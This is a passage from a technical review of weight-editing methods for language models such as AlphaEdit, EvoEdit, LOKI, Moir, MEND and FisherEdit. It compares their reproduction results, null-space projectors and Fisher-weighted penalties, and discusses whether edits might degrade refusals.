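of the intended change for the edit key $k$. Removing more directions shortens $Pk$, so the edit falls further short of its target. *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* draws the same conclusion, that a fact is hard to edit when little of its key lies in the null space. The directions that carry other knowledge also carry part of the new fact, and a stricter projector cannot remove one without the other.

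These ablations used about 1,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100, a scale at which AlphaEdit still works well, so they don't rule out that the projector matters more in longer runs. They also compared only the three editing scores. With the projector on, the edited Llama model did noticeably worse at writing code (HumanEval) and answering graduate-level science questions (GPQA), which the original experiments had not tested. The paper doesn't report scores on either test with the projector off.

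### The reproduction study

Suresh and Hariharan reran AlphaEdit with the official code, changing only what was needed to make it run. They first repeated the original 2,000-edit experiment on the same three models and closely reproduced its editing scores. Efficacy, generalization and specificity were all within about one point of the published scores on CounterFact, and the largest gap on zsRE was about two points.

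They then continued to 10,000 edits and added Llama3.2-3B. The table gives efficacy and specificity on CounterFact, in percent.

| Model | Unedited | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 7.8 / 89.5 | 99.3 / 69.0 | 49.0 / 49.5 | 69.4 / 52.9 |
| GPT-J | 15.7 / 83.4 | 99.8 / 75.7 | 48.3 / 51.4 | 97.8 / 62.2 |
| GPT-2 XL | 22.1 / 78.1 | 99.5 / 66.1 | 49.2 / 51.3 | 48.5 / 51.8 |
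| Llama3.2-3B | 11.2 / 87.1 | 97.5 / 66.5 | 48.2 / 46.7 | 47.5 / 44.9 |

After 5,000 edits, all four models score at about chance level. After 10,000, GPT-J has almost completely recovered and Llama3-8B has partly recovered, but the other two have not. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the null space may have filled up at around 5,000 edits, but they leave open whether GPT-J's recovery is real or results from a fault in the evaluation.

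There are good reasons to doubt the 5,000-edit figures. A model that has lost all its edits should not regain them after 5,000 more, and other experiments with 5,000 edits found high efficacy. Liu and colleagues measured 95.9% for AlphaEdit on GPT-J, using a stricter test in which the new answer must be the model's most likely output. *FedAlphaEdit* reports 97.1% on GPT-2 XL when a single party makes all the edits. But *EvoEdit* (Lyu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) independently supports the 10,000-edit result for Llama3-8B, reporting 66.8% efficacy and 51.8% specificity, close to the figures in the table.

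However, AlphaEdit can fail by 5,000 edits. When Liu and colleagues applied that many CounterFact edits one at a time, AlphaEdit's efficacy fell to 0% on both Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct, while MEMIT with an added term for earlier edits reached 87.1% and 85.3%. On GPT-J, AlphaEdit did better, with 95.9% to MEMIT's 74.5%. The number of edits AlphaEdit can handle therefore depends heavily on the model, and probably on the batch size too.

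#### General abilities

Suresh and Hariharan also tested general abilities after every 1,000 edits. They used the six tasks from the original paper and added BoolQ (yes/no reading comprehension), HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending for a passage) and XSTest (a refusal benchmark covered later). They report F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1.

Llama3-8B was the only model that scored well on most of the tasks before editing, and its results confirmed the original finding up to 3,000 edits. Its MMLU score was 0.61 before editing and 0.60 after 3,000 edits, but then fell to 0.52 at 5,000, 0.19 at 7,000 and 0.11 at 10,000. Its score for judging the sentiment of film reviews dropped from 0.98 to 0.38 over the whole run. Its BoolQ score fell from 0.61 at 5,000 edits to 0.15 at 6,000.

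These results also make the CounterFact figures for Llama3-8B look odd. According to those figures, the model did not distinguish edited answers from original ones at 5,000 edits, yet it still did well on most general tasks. At 10,000 edits, it had lost most of its general abilities, but its CounterFact scores had improved.

Llama3.2-3B deteriorated much sooner. Its MMLU score fell from 0.54 to 0.16 after 1,000 edits and to 0.09 after 2,000. Its CounterFact efficacy was still 97.5% at 2,000 edits, so the editing scores alone would not have revealed the damage. The model collapsed abruptly, as models did with older editors, although Suresh and Hariharan write that none of their models did. GPT-J and GPT-2 XL appear more stable, largely because their scores were already low before editing. GPT-J, for example, started at 0.19 on MMLU.

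#### Newer models

Besides Llama3.2-3B, Suresh and Hariharan tested AlphaEdit on four other recent models that the original paper had not covered. On Qwen2.5-3B, efficacy was 99.8% after 2,000 edits, and specificity fell only from 84.0% to 80.0%. On Llama3.2-1B, efficacy was 91.7%, but specificity fell from 85.1% to 60.0%.

On Phi-3 (3.8 billion parameters), CounterFact efficacy was 46.4% before editing and 48.9% afterwards. The benchmark hardly measured anything here, since for the prompt "The capital of France is", the unedited model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.00014 and "Berlin" 0.00017, even though it wrote fluent and accurate text in other tests. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that the way Phi-3 fuses several of its weight matrices makes AlphaEdit target the wrong layer or token. They did not test this, and the matrix that AlphaEdit edits is not one of the fused ones. They also consider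 a simpler possibility, that a model trained for conversation does not respond normally to bare sentence fragments.

The failure on Gemma-2 (2 billion parameters) is more convincing. The first scores were near zero, partly because the model's tokenizer added a special marker to the start of every answer and the evaluation code scored the marker instead of the word. After Suresh and Hariharan fixed this, the unedited model clearly preferred "Paris" to "Berlin". AlphaEdit still reached only 45.3% efficacy on CounterFact, and the model's efficacy on zsRE fell from 10.9% before editing to 0.4% after.

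Suresh and Hariharan attribute this to a normalization step that Gemma-2 applies to the output of each MLP layer. AlphaEdit calculates how much to change that output on the assumption that the change passes directly into the rest of the model, but Gemma-2 rescales the output first. That could well explain why the edits miss their targets. Their suggestion that it might also cause the protection to fail is less convincing, because if the layer's output for a protected key is truly unchanged, the rescaled output is unchanged too.

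#### Incoherent text

One problem remained unsolved: the study's scores for generated text were lower than the original paper's. Variety was 8–15% lower and consistency roughly three to ten times lower, and much of the edited models' text was incoherent.

They traced part of the problem to the official code for generating text, which can misalign the longer prompts in a batch. Replacing that code and running prompts one at a time brought the unedited models' consistency scores closer to the published values. The edited models still produced incoherent text, so either another bug remains or editing damages open-ended generation in a way the three editing scores don't measure.

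There is some evidence of a bug. Lyu and colleagues report a consistency score of 32.9 for Llama-3.2-3B after 2,000 edits with AlphaEdit, while Suresh and Hariharan report 1.8 for the same model and number of edits. Whether there is a bug also matters for refusals and bias, because both appear in free text.

### Three attempts at repair

Liu and colleagues propose BetaEdit, which changes AlphaEdit in two ways. It restores MEMIT's penalty on disturbing the protected keys, which limits leakage through the projector. It also recomputes the projector about every 1,000 edits from a matrix that includes the keys of earlier edits, so that new edits avoid the directions that earlier ones used.

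After 10,000 single CounterFact edits, BetaEdit's efficacy was 73.2% on Llama3-8B-Instruct and 78.5% on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, while AlphaEdit's and MEMIT's were zero on both. Llama still scored 57.4 on MMLU after BetaEdit's edits. On these two models, removing either of BetaEdit's two changes reduced efficacy at 10,000 edits to zero. On GPT-J, AlphaEdit's efficacy was already 82.6%, and BetaEdit raised it only to 86.0%.

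The repair does not prevent damage to neighboring facts. Under Liu and colleagues' stricter measure, which requires the correct answer to be the model's most likely output, specificity fell from 21.8% before editing to 10.2% on Llama3-8B-Instruct, and from 14.0% to 3.8% on Qwen3-4B-Instruct.

EvoEdit, the method of Lyu and colleagues, updates the projector after every batch. It takes the part of the new edit keys that lies in the current free space, finds the main directions $Q$ of that part, and subtracts them from the projector:

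$$P_{\text{new}} = P_{\text{old}} - QQ^\top.$$

Later edits then avoid those directions just as they avoid the ones Wikipedia text occupies, so the separate penalty for earlier edits is no longer needed. To test whether this preserves old edits, Lyu and colleagues applied 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B one at a time, then retested the first 100. With AlphaEdit, accuracy on those facts had fallen by 53% on the original prompts and 34% on paraphrases. With EvoEdit, it had fallen by 2% and 7%.

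EvoEdit helps most in long runs. After 10,000 edits to Llama-3-8B in batches of 100, it had 98.3% efficacy, 91.2% generalization and 63.9% specificity, compared with 66.8%, 58.3% and 51.8% for AlphaEdit. But EvoEdit starts from the same approximate null space, so the original leakage remains. Its free space also shrinks, because each edit can remove up to one direction. An edited layer of Llama-3-8B has 14,336 directions, so a long enough sequence of edits could leave too few for new ones.

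*LOKI* (Eskandar, Sirera Perelló and colleagues, 2026) does not use a protected sample. Collecting the Wikipedia keys for Llama-3-8B took the team about 56 hours on one GPU. LOKI instead uses the null space of the weight matrix $W$ itself, which is the set of directions that $W$ currently maps to zero. In Llama-3-8B, $W$ turns keys with 14,336 entries into outputs with 4,096, so its null space has at least 10,240 dimensions. For each edit, LOKI also chooses which layers to change, and it finds the weight change by gradient descent.

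To support this choice, Eskandar and colleagues prove that any direction no training key uses must lie in the null space of $W$. This doesn't guarantee protection, which would require the converse, that no protected key has a component in the null space of $W$. A key can have a component there that doesn't affect the layer's output before an edit but may affect it afterward. In measurements on Llama-3 and Mistral-7B, LOKI's null space was closer to AlphaEdit's than a random subspace of the same size would be, which makes the approach reasonable but doesn't prove that it preserves anything.

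After 1,000 single zsRE edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, LOKI nevertheless scored higher than AlphaEdit for efficacy (91% vs. 76%) and specificity (88% vs. 65%), and about the same for generalization (87% vs. 88%). Switching off LOKI's projection cut its specificity to 49%. AlphaEdit's projector hardly mattered in the FisherEdit ablation, but it removed only a few dozen directions, whereas LOKI's removes more than a quarter of all directions. LOKI also has no separate term for earlier edits.

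Eskandar and colleagues also tested longer edits that correct false statements in generated passages. After 600 of these edits, AlphaEdit had left Llama-3-8B-Instruct almost unusable, with a specificity of 5%, while LOKI kept specificity at 85%. The limit of a few thousand edits suggested by CounterFact therefore applies to short facts, and AlphaEdit can fail much sooner on other material. LOKI's own tests stop at 1,000 edits, so they don't show whether it would withstand as many edits as BetaEdit or EvoEdit.

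### What remains of the original claim

AlphaEdit's original editing scores hold up at the paper's scale of 2,000 short facts, and so does the finding that Llama3-8B keeps its general abilities up to about 3,000 edits.

AlphaEdit's theoretical guarantee is much weaker than it appears. Its projector is approximate, so edits can still change the outputs it is meant to preserve, and these changes can grow as the weights move further from their original values. Most of the protection seems to come from the penalties on large updates and on disturbing earlier edits, which don't guarantee that anything stays unchanged.

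The projector makes almost no difference to the editing scores, but whether it helps preserve refusals is unknown. Testing this would require editing a chat model with and without the projector and counting how often each version refuses.

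## Moir: choosing which activations to protect

MEMIT and AlphaEdit use different constraints, but both normally take their protected keys from Wikipedia. In *Moir*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue that this choice determines which abilities survive editing. Encyclopedic prose produces few of the keys that a model uses when it writes code or works through arithmetic, so an editor that protects only the keys from Wikipedia can disturb the others. Kwon and colleagues propose having the model write the sample text itself.

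### Why only the key covariance matters

In ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, the sample text affects an edit only through the matrix $C = K_0K_0^\top$, which Kwon and colleagues call the key covariance and divide by the number of tokens to make its entries averages. Two samples with the same covariance therefore lead to the same edit, even if the texts are about different subjects.

An editor could in principle use more information than this. Some changes to a layer's output affect the model's predictions far more than others, so it might seem wise to penalize those changes more heavily. Kwon and colleagues prove that doing so would make no difference to an edit that must hit its target exactly. Let $A$ be a matrix that weights the input directions of the layer and $G$ one that weights its output directions. The problem is to minimize

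$$\mathrm{Tr}(G\,\Delta A\,\Delta^\top)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Delta K_1 = R_1,$$

and a solution is

$$\Delta = R_1\left(K_1^\top A^{-1}K_1\right)^{-1}K_1^\top A^{-1}.$$

$G$ has dropped out. With $A = C$ and a single new key, this is ROME's formula.

To see why, consider one row of $\Delta$, which controls one entry of the layer's output. The constraint fixes what that row must return for the new keys, so the only remaining choice is how it treats all other keys. Suppose this output entry now counts ten times as much as before. Every option for the row becomes ten times as costly, and the cheapest option is still the same one. (A general $G$ also mixes the output entries, but rotating the output coordinates removes the mixing.)

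MEMIT approaches this solution as its penalty weight $\lambda$ goes to zero. The proof doesn't apply at ordinary values of $\lambda$, but neither MEMIT's formula nor AlphaEdit's contains output weighting. The proposition doesn't establish which sample is best or how much the choice matters in practice.

### Letting the model write the sample

Moir (short for Memories Of Internal Representations) replaces Wikipedia with text generated by the model to be edited. It picks a random token from the model's vocabulary and has the model continue for up to 256 tokens, sampling from its ordinary output probabilities. It generates 100,000 texts this way and keeps them all, including nonsensical ones. It then runs the texts through the model, records the keys in each layer to be edited, and averages $kk^\top$ over all tokens. The resulting matrix replaces the Wikipedia one, and the editor is otherwise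 unchanged. Generating the text takes about two hours per model.

The random token is meant to keep the model from repeatedly writing the same kinds of text. When Kwon and colleagues started OLMo-2-7B-Instruct from only the start-of-text marker, more than 52% of its outputs began with the marker for an assistant's chat turn, and many continued with stock phrases such as "Certainly!". With a random first token, the most common opening accounted for only 0.66% of outputs, and the texts included program code, quiz questions, French prose and a mathematical proof. Longer random openings worked less well. On a combined score for preserved abilities, averaged over runs of 1,000 to 5,000 MEMIT edits, one random token scored 0.61, four scored 0.57, and the start-of-text marker alone scored 0.54.

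### Wikipedia, pretraining text and self-generated text

If Wikipedia is too narrow, the model's training data should be a better sample. Kwon and colleagues could test this on OLMo-2 because its developers published the pretraining data. They computed separate covariances for web text, code, scientific papers, mathematics and Wikipedia, then combined them in the proportions used in training, which were about 95% web text and 0.1% Wikipedia.

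The table gives OLMo-2's scores after MEMIT wrote 2,000 CounterFact edits in one batch. GSM8K consists of grade-school math word problems.

| Protected sample | GSM8K | HumanEval (code) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 77.3 | 39.0 | 59.2 |
| Wikipedia, usual version | 35.2 | 14.0 | 52.7 |
| Wikipedia, from the Dolma corpus | 37.8 | 23.2 | 55.0 |
| Pretraining mixture | 48.5 | 23.8 | 55.2 |
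| Self-generated text | 48.3 | 26.8 | 54.8 |

The GSM8K results support the argument, since both broader samples did clearly better than either version of Wikipedia. The code results are harder to interpret, because switching to another copy of Wikipedia recovered most of the difference, and a lack of code in Wikipedia cannot explain that. HumanEval has only 164 problems, and the model got one attempt at each, so some of the variation is probably noise.

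Protecting more also made the edits less reliable. Efficacy was 82.9% with Wikipedia, 78.7% with the pretraining mixture and 76.7% with self-generated text. Kwon and colleagues measure efficacy as the share of the new answer's tokens that the model ranks first, which is stricter than CounterFact's usual comparison. No sample prevented the damage in longer runs. After 5,000 edits, GSM8K accuracy was 0.9% with Wikipedia, 3.0% with self-generated text and 5.1% with the pretraining mixture.

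Kwon and colleagues had not expected self-generated text to match the real pretraining data. They suggest that later training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, moves the model's internal activity away from what its pretraining data would produce. As evidence, they measured how well the model predicts various documents. Its own random-token texts resembled the assistant-training data on this measure, while Wikipedia was three to four times further away. However, two collections of text can be equally predictable and still produce quite different keys. The closer match also brought no clear advantage over the pretraining mixture in the editing test. The stronger argument for the method is practical, since most developers don't publish their training data but anyone with the weights can generate text.

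### Results with AlphaEdit

With AlphaEdit, the choice of sample mattered a great deal for one model and very little for two others. The table shows GSM8K accuracy, in percent, after 20,000 edits in one batch and after 5,000 edits applied one at a time.

| Model | Unedited | Batch, Wikipedia | Batch, self-generated | Sequential, Wikipedia | Sequential, self-generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 77.3 | 74.5 | 75.5 | 73.9 | 75.6 |
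| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.8 | 71.8 | 71.6 | 66.4 | 68.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 88.2 | 10.9 | 79.9 | 0.2 | 56.5 |

Kwon and colleagues describe the typical damage as a loss of math and coding ability while encyclopedic knowledge stays intact. The loss was broader on Qwen3, whose MMLU score fell from 73.0 to 53.5 after the 20,000 batch edits with Wikipedia as the sample, and to 67.7 with self-generated text.

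Weaker editing explains part of the batch result. After 10,000 edits to Qwen3, efficacy was 62.0% with Wikipedia and 47.4% with self-generated text, and a model that has learned fewer edits should keep more of its abilities. The sequential runs are a fairer test because the two samples gave almost the same efficacy after 2,000 edits to Qwen3 (95.6% and 94.7%). In those runs, GSM8K accuracy was 55.4% with Wikipedia and 80.6% with self-generated text.

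In those runs, however, specificity after the 2,000 edits was lower with self-generated text (49.8%) than with Wikipedia (67.9%). It was also lower on the other two models, by 16 points on OLMo-2 and 10 points on Llama-3.1. This is expected because CounterFact's neighboring facts are the kind Wikipedia describes, and a sample with less encyclopedic text protects them less.

It is unclear why Qwen3 depends so heavily on the sample. The reason is not that it absorbed more edits than the other models. After 5,000 sequential edits with Wikipedia, efficacy was 81.4% on Qwen3 and 82.9% on Llama-3.1, which kept most of its math ability.

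### How the sample can matter if the projector does little

The Qwen3 result seems to conflict with the ablations in *FisherEdit*, where turning off AlphaEdit's nearly inactive default projector barely changed the editing scores. If the projector has so little effect, the choice of text used to compute it should have little effect too.

Kwon and colleagues chose the eigenvalue cutoff (0.02, 0.005, 0.001 or 0.0005) that worked best on validation data for each model, rather than simply using the default projector. A lower cutoff gives the sample more influence over the edit. The ablations also stopped at about 1,000 edits and didn't measure math. On Qwen3, the two samples were only 3.5 points apart on GSM8K after 1,000 sequential edits, and the large gap opened later. For OLMo-2 and Llama-3.1, the two papers agree that the projector's details make little difference.

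Kwon and colleagues don't report the cutoffs they chose or how many directions each projector removed. The same cutoff can remove more directions with one sample than with another, so self-generated text might have helped Qwen3 partly by making the projector stricter. The lower efficacy in the batch runs fits that explanation, but the sequential runs don't fit it well, because self-generated text lowered specificity there, whereas a stricter projector raised it in the FisherEdit experiments. Comparing the texts with the same number of directions removed would show how much the choice of text contributes.

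Wikipedia samples can also work well with a different constraint. *CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues, 2026) uses them to estimate how much each weight change would alter the model's predictions on that text, and confines edits to directions where the effect is small. After 3,000 edits from each of three datasets, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored between 74.0% and 76.5% on GSM8K, compared with 73.5% before editing. With AlphaEdit, it scored between 37.5% and 58.0%. These results show that an editor can preserve arithmetic without sampling any arithmetic, but they don't isolate the effect of the constraint, because CrispEdit also changes later layers and uses gradient descent.

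### What this implies for refusals

Refusals could be exposed in the same way as Qwen3's arithmetic. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the protected key was $(1, 0)$ and the edit had to raise the output for the key $(0.6, 0.8)$ by 1. Suppose that a dangerous request produces the key $(0.1, 0.995)$, which is almost perpendicular to the protected key and absent from the sample. The unconstrained edit, $(0.6, 0.8)$, shifts the output for this refusal key by

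$$0.6\times0.1 + 0.8\times0.995 \approx 0.86.$$

The projected edit, $(0, 1.25)$, disturbs the refusal key by $1.25\times0.995\approx1.24$. This is about 45% more than the unprojected edit does, and more than the intended change for the edited fact.

Protecting the refusal key instead of the Wikipedia key would reverse the problem. The edit would then have to be a multiple of $(0.995, -0.1)$, and reaching its target would shift the output for $(1, 0)$ by about 1.92. Protecting both keys would leave no direction for the edit. A real layer has thousands of directions, so an edit there could probably reach its target without changing the output for either key.

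Adding a few refusal prompts to a large Wikipedia sample might not be enough to protect refusals. Because $C$ is an average over tokens, rare text has little weight in it. If the refusal key made up 0.5% of the sample in the example, the second direction would have an eigenvalue of about 0.005. That is below AlphaEdit's usual cutoff of 0.01, so AlphaEdit would still treat the direction as free. MEMIT would penalize changes to the refusal key, but with only 0.5% of the total weight. Protecting refusals would therefore require giving them extra weight or lowering the cutoff.

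All of this is an inference from the geometry, since nobody has shown that refusal keys in a real chat model lie mostly outside the directions occupied by keys from Wikipedia text.

Moir's self-generated text may not solve this problem either. Kwon and colleagues print 30 selected texts for each way of starting the model. They label five of the texts that began from the opening marker as refusals, including one about a malicious script, but none of those that began from a random token. The selections are too small to give reliable frequencies, but the random token is meant to steer the model away from its chat behavior, which includes refusing. Texts that open directly with an assistant's turn contain no user request before the reply. The keys that arise while a model reads a dangerous request could therefore be rare in both kinds of text.

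Kwon and colleagues tested math, code, general knowledge and commonsense reasoning, but not refusal. Suresh and Hariharan measured refusals after AlphaEdit edits, using the official code, but did not vary the protected sample. *DNAlign* (2026) applies the projection for the opposite purpose, protecting the model's handling of neutral prompts while steering it toward safer answers to harmful ones. No published experiment appears to have put refusal prompts into the protected sample, edited facts, and then counted how often the model still refused.

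## Penalties on weight changes and output changes

MEMIT and AlphaEdit protect the keys of some sample text. An older approach needs no sample and limits how much the weights can change, on the assumption that a model with nearly the same weights will behave in nearly the same way. Other editors penalize changes in the model's predictions. FisherEdit and CrispEdit combine the two ideas by restricting each weight change according to how strongly it would alter the predictions.

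### Limits on the weights

Zhu, Rawat and colleagues (2020), in *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models*, fine-tuned BERT and ALBERT, two early language models, to change facts such as the continent of the Della Pia Glacier. Fine-tuning on the new facts alone reduced accuracy on the other facts almost to zero. Ideally, the training would also cap the increase in the model's average error on every unchanged fact, but checking so many facts at each step is expensive. Zhu and colleagues therefore capped the change in the weights:

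$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{x} L(x;\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\theta-\theta_0\|\le\delta.$$

Here $\theta_0$ stands for the original weights, $\theta$ for the edited ones, and the sum runs over $m$ training sentences that state the new facts. The most stable results came from the $\ell_\infty$ norm, under which no single weight may move by more than $\delta$. After each training step, the editor cuts any change larger than $\delta$ back to $\delta$. The model doesn't learn the new facts if $\delta$ is very small, and the limit has no effect if $\delta$ is large.

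Meng and colleagues tested this method on single CounterFact edits to GPT-J. Adding the limit to fine-tuning protected other subjects, raising specificity from 10.3% to 78.6%, close to the unedited model's 83.0%. Efficacy was nearly perfect with or without the limit. However, the model often learned each new fact only for some wordings, and generalization fell from 96.6% to 47.9%. After a similar edit to GPT-2 XL changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he developed vaccines when given one prompt and that he discovered radium when given another.

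A fixed limit also suits only a certain number of edits, because more facts require a larger change. For their experiments with up to 10,000 facts, Meng and colleagues replaced the limit with weight decay, a soft penalty, and had to tune its strength for that number.

RECT and PRUNE reduce an update that another editor has computed. RECT divides each entry of the weight change by the original weight to get its relative change. It keeps the entries with the largest relative change at full size and sets the rest to zero, which limits how many weights an edit alters.

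PRUNE restricts the accumulated change to a weight matrix after a series of edits. It computes the singular values of that change, which measure how strongly the change amplifies inputs along different directions. It then shrinks any singular value larger than the largest one in the original weight matrix. This keeps small differences in the edited matrix's input from causing large differences in its output.

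In experiments by Fang and colleagues, RECT preserved neighboring facts better than MEMIT but not as well as AlphaEdit. The comparison in *FisherEdit* is less informative. After about 1,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, RECT's efficacy was 33.9% and PRUNE's was 35.5%, so their specificity of roughly 70% mostly reflects failed edits. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, PRUNE's scores match ROME's to two decimal places on all three measures, probably because PRUNE had no update large enough to compress.

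None of these limits depends on how the weights affect the model's output, so two changes of the same size count equally even if one leaves every prediction intact and the other makes the model's output ungrammatical.

### KL penalties in ROME and MEND

A KL penalty measures the change in the model's predictions directly. ROME uses one while it searches for the value $v_*$ that will make the model give the new answer. Let $P_z$ be the model's predictions when the edited layer returns a candidate value $z$ at the subject's last token, and let $P$ be the original predictions. ROME chooses

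$$v_*=\arg\min_z\;\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}-\log P_z(o^*\mid x_j+p)\;+\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_z(\cdot\mid p')\,\|\,P(\cdot\mid p')\big).$$

The first term makes the new answer $o^*$ likely after the edit prompt $p$, which is preceded by various short texts $x_j$. The second keeps the predictions for $p'$, which is always the subject's name followed by "is a", close to the original ones. Meng and colleagues set the weight $\beta$ to 0.0625 on GPT-J.

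For the Gazi University edit, the penalty covers only the prompt "Gazi University is a", so it does not constrain the model's outputs about the Turkish Red Crescent, let alone its refusals. ROME also finishes this search before it changes any weights, so the penalty cannot account for side effects of the weight change.

MEND (Model Editor Networks with Gradient Decomposition) measures its penalty on unrelated text. It trains a second network, called a hypernetwork, to turn the gradient for a new fact, which ordinary fine-tuning would use to update the weights directly, into a weight change. For one token, the gradient of a weight matrix is the product of a column vector and a row vector. The hypernetwork only has to transform these two vectors, which makes the method practical for large models.

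During training, the hypernetwork proposes a change from the original weights $W$ to new weights $\tilde W$. It then receives a penalty of

$$\mathcal L=-c\,\log p_{\tilde W}(y\mid x')\;+\;\mathrm{KL}\big(p_W(\cdot\mid x_{\text{loc}})\,\|\,p_{\tilde W}(\cdot\mid x_{\text{loc}})\big),$$

where $x'$ is a paraphrase of the edit prompt, $y$ is the new answer and $c$ is a constant. The KL term is MEND's locality loss. According to *PropMEND* (2025), which builds on the method, $x_{\text{loc}}$ is a random question from Natural Questions, a collection of questions that people typed into Google.

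MEND applies this penalty only while training the hypernetwork. Afterward, the hypernetwork produces each edit in a single pass, without checking its effect on other prompts. This makes MEND fast. Meng and colleagues used it to write 10,000 facts into GPT-J in 98 seconds, while ROME needed more than 12 hours. However, the protection depends on how well the hypernetwork generalizes to new edits and prompts.

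MEND's protection of unrelated outputs carried over to random questions but not to neighboring facts. When Meng and colleagues used MEND to make single edits to GPT-2 XL, specificity on zsRE, whose control questions are random, stayed at 24.1%, compared with 24.2% before editing. On CounterFact, which tests neighboring facts, specificity fell from 78.1% to 37.9%. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model also placed Robert Millikan, another physicist, in medicine. Training MEND's hypernetwork on CounterFact edits improved generalization to 97.0% but reduced specificity to 5.5%.

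MEND also copes badly with long sequences of edits. *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks* (2023) explains that it gradually loses its ability to edit as the weights move away from those it was trained on. A successor called MALMEN can write thousands of facts at once. When Ikram and colleagues applied 3,000 edits with MEND to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model's accuracy on grade-school math fell from 73.5% to zero. (A later section covers MEND's effect on demographic bias.)

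### How a weight change becomes an output change

For small edits, a penalty on output changes is equivalent to a particular penalty on weight changes. Put all the entries of the weight change into one long vector $u$. For a given prompt, the KL divergence between the original and edited predictions is

$$\ell(u)=\sum_y p_W(y)\,\big[\log p_W(y)-\log p_{W+u}(y)\big],$$

where $y$ runs over the possible next tokens. The derivation in *FisherEdit* expands this function around $u=0$.

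With no weight change, the two distributions are identical and $\ell(0)=0$. The slope there is zero too, because

$$\nabla\ell(0)=-\sum_y p_W(y)\,\nabla\log p_W(y)=-\nabla\sum_y p_W(y)=-\nabla 1=0.$$

The first term that can differ from zero is therefore the curvature. Differentiating $\log p$ twice gives

$$\nabla^2\log p=\frac{\nabla^2p}{p}-(\nabla\log p)(\nabla\log p)^\top.$$

Multiply this by $-p$ and sum over all tokens. The term with $\nabla^2p$ vanishes because the probabilities always sum to 1, which leaves

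$$F=\sum_y p_W(y)\,\big(\nabla\log p_W(y)\big)\big(\nabla\log p_W(y)\big)^\top.$$

This is the Fisher matrix. Averaged over a set of prompts, it gives

$$\mathrm{KL}\approx\tfrac12\,u^\top F u.$$

A diagonal entry of $F$ measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to one weight, and it is large if a small change to that weight strongly affects the probabilities of likely tokens. The off-diagonal entries show whether the effects of changing two weights reinforce or cancel each other. MEND's penalty compares the distributions in the same order as this derivation and ROME's in the reverse order, but the order makes no difference for small changes.

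An editor that penalizes every weight equally in effect assumes that $F$ is a multiple of the identity matrix. Suppose that a model has two weights, with $F=\mathrm{diag}(100,1)$, and that an edit requires $u_1+u_2=1$. A uniform penalty minimizes $u_1^2+u_2^2$ and so chooses $(0.5,0.5)$. The approximate KL cost is

$$\tfrac12\left(100\times0.25+1\times0.25\right)\approx12.6.$$

A Fisher-weighted penalty instead minimizes $100u_1^2+u_2^2$. The minimum has $100u_1=u_2$, which gives $(1/101,\,100/101)$, or about $(0.01,0.99)$, and disturbs the predictions by about 0.5. Both changes make the edit, but the Fisher-weighted one disturbs the predictions about 25 times less because it falls almost entirely on the weight that hardly affects them. It does so even though it is longer than the unweighted change (0.99 against 0.71).

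MEMIT's penalty, $\lambda\|\Delta K_0\|_F^2$, lies between these extremes. It weights each input direction by how strongly the protected text activates it, but it weights all directions in the layer's output equally, regardless of how they affect later layers.

### FisherEdit: a separate price for every weight

FisherEdit removes AlphaEdit's projector and charges for each weight according to its Fisher value. In the notation used earlier, it solves

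$$\min_\Delta\;\|\Delta K_1-R_1\|_F^2+\|\Delta K_p\|_F^2+\lambda\sum_{i,j}F_{ij}\Delta_{ij}^2.$$

The first two terms write the new facts and protect earlier edits, as in AlphaEdit. In the last term, $F_{ij}$ is the Fisher value of the weight in row $i$ and column $j$.

In MEMIT and AlphaEdit, every row of $W$ faces the same penalty, so one matrix inverse serves them all. In FisherEdit each row has its own list of prices, and the editor must solve for the rows separately. Let $\delta_i$ and $r_i$ be the $i$th rows of $\Delta$ and $R_1$, and let $D_i$ be the diagonal matrix of Fisher values for that row. Setting the derivative to zero gives

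$$\delta_i=r_iK_1^\top\left(K_1K_1^\top+K_pK_p^\top+\lambda D_i\right)^{-1}.$$

For Llama-3-8B, this would mean inverting a 14,336 × 14,336 matrix 4,096 times for each edited layer. FisherEdit avoids this with the Woodbury identity, a formula that replaces each large inverse with one whose size is the number of edit keys so far. This greatly reduces computation with a few hundred keys, but the benefit shrinks as edits accumulate. The experiments stop at 1,000 edits.

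#### Two approximations

The Fisher matrix for even one layer is too large to store, so FisherEdit keeps only its diagonal. The diagonal ignores interactions between weights. Suppose 1,000 weights each have a Fisher value of 1 and all push the same prediction in the same direction. If an edit moves each of them by 0.01, the diagonal gives a penalty of 0.05, but the full matrix gives 50. A factual edit moves many weights together, so the diagonal could seriously underestimate the damage.

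FisherEdit also computes the Fisher values only once, before editing begins, but this seems to matter less. In each edited layer, 72% to 75% of the weights that started in the most sensitive tenth were still there after 1,000 edits. Updating the values after every batch slightly lowered the scores.

#### Results

The table compares FisherEdit with AlphaEdit after 975 CounterFact edits in batches of 100. Each cell gives efficacy, generalization and specificity, in percent.

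| Model | AlphaEdit | FisherEdit |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 99.8 / 90.2 / 73.3 | 99.9 / 90.9 / 75.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 100.0 / 64.2 / 66.4 | 99.9 / 71.1 / 66.7 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 99.5 / 75.8 / 72.8 | 99.4 / 79.5 / 73.3 |

FisherEdit's clearest advantage is in generalization. Its lead in specificity on Llama mostly disappeared when the experiment was repeated with three random orderings of the edits, with FisherEdit averaging 73.9% and AlphaEdit 73.8%. In the original ordering, replacing the Fisher values with a uniform penalty lowered FisherEdit's specificity from 75.7% to 72.2%. This is the most direct evidence that the individual penalties help protect neighboring facts, but *FisherEdit* does not report repeating this comparison with other orderings.

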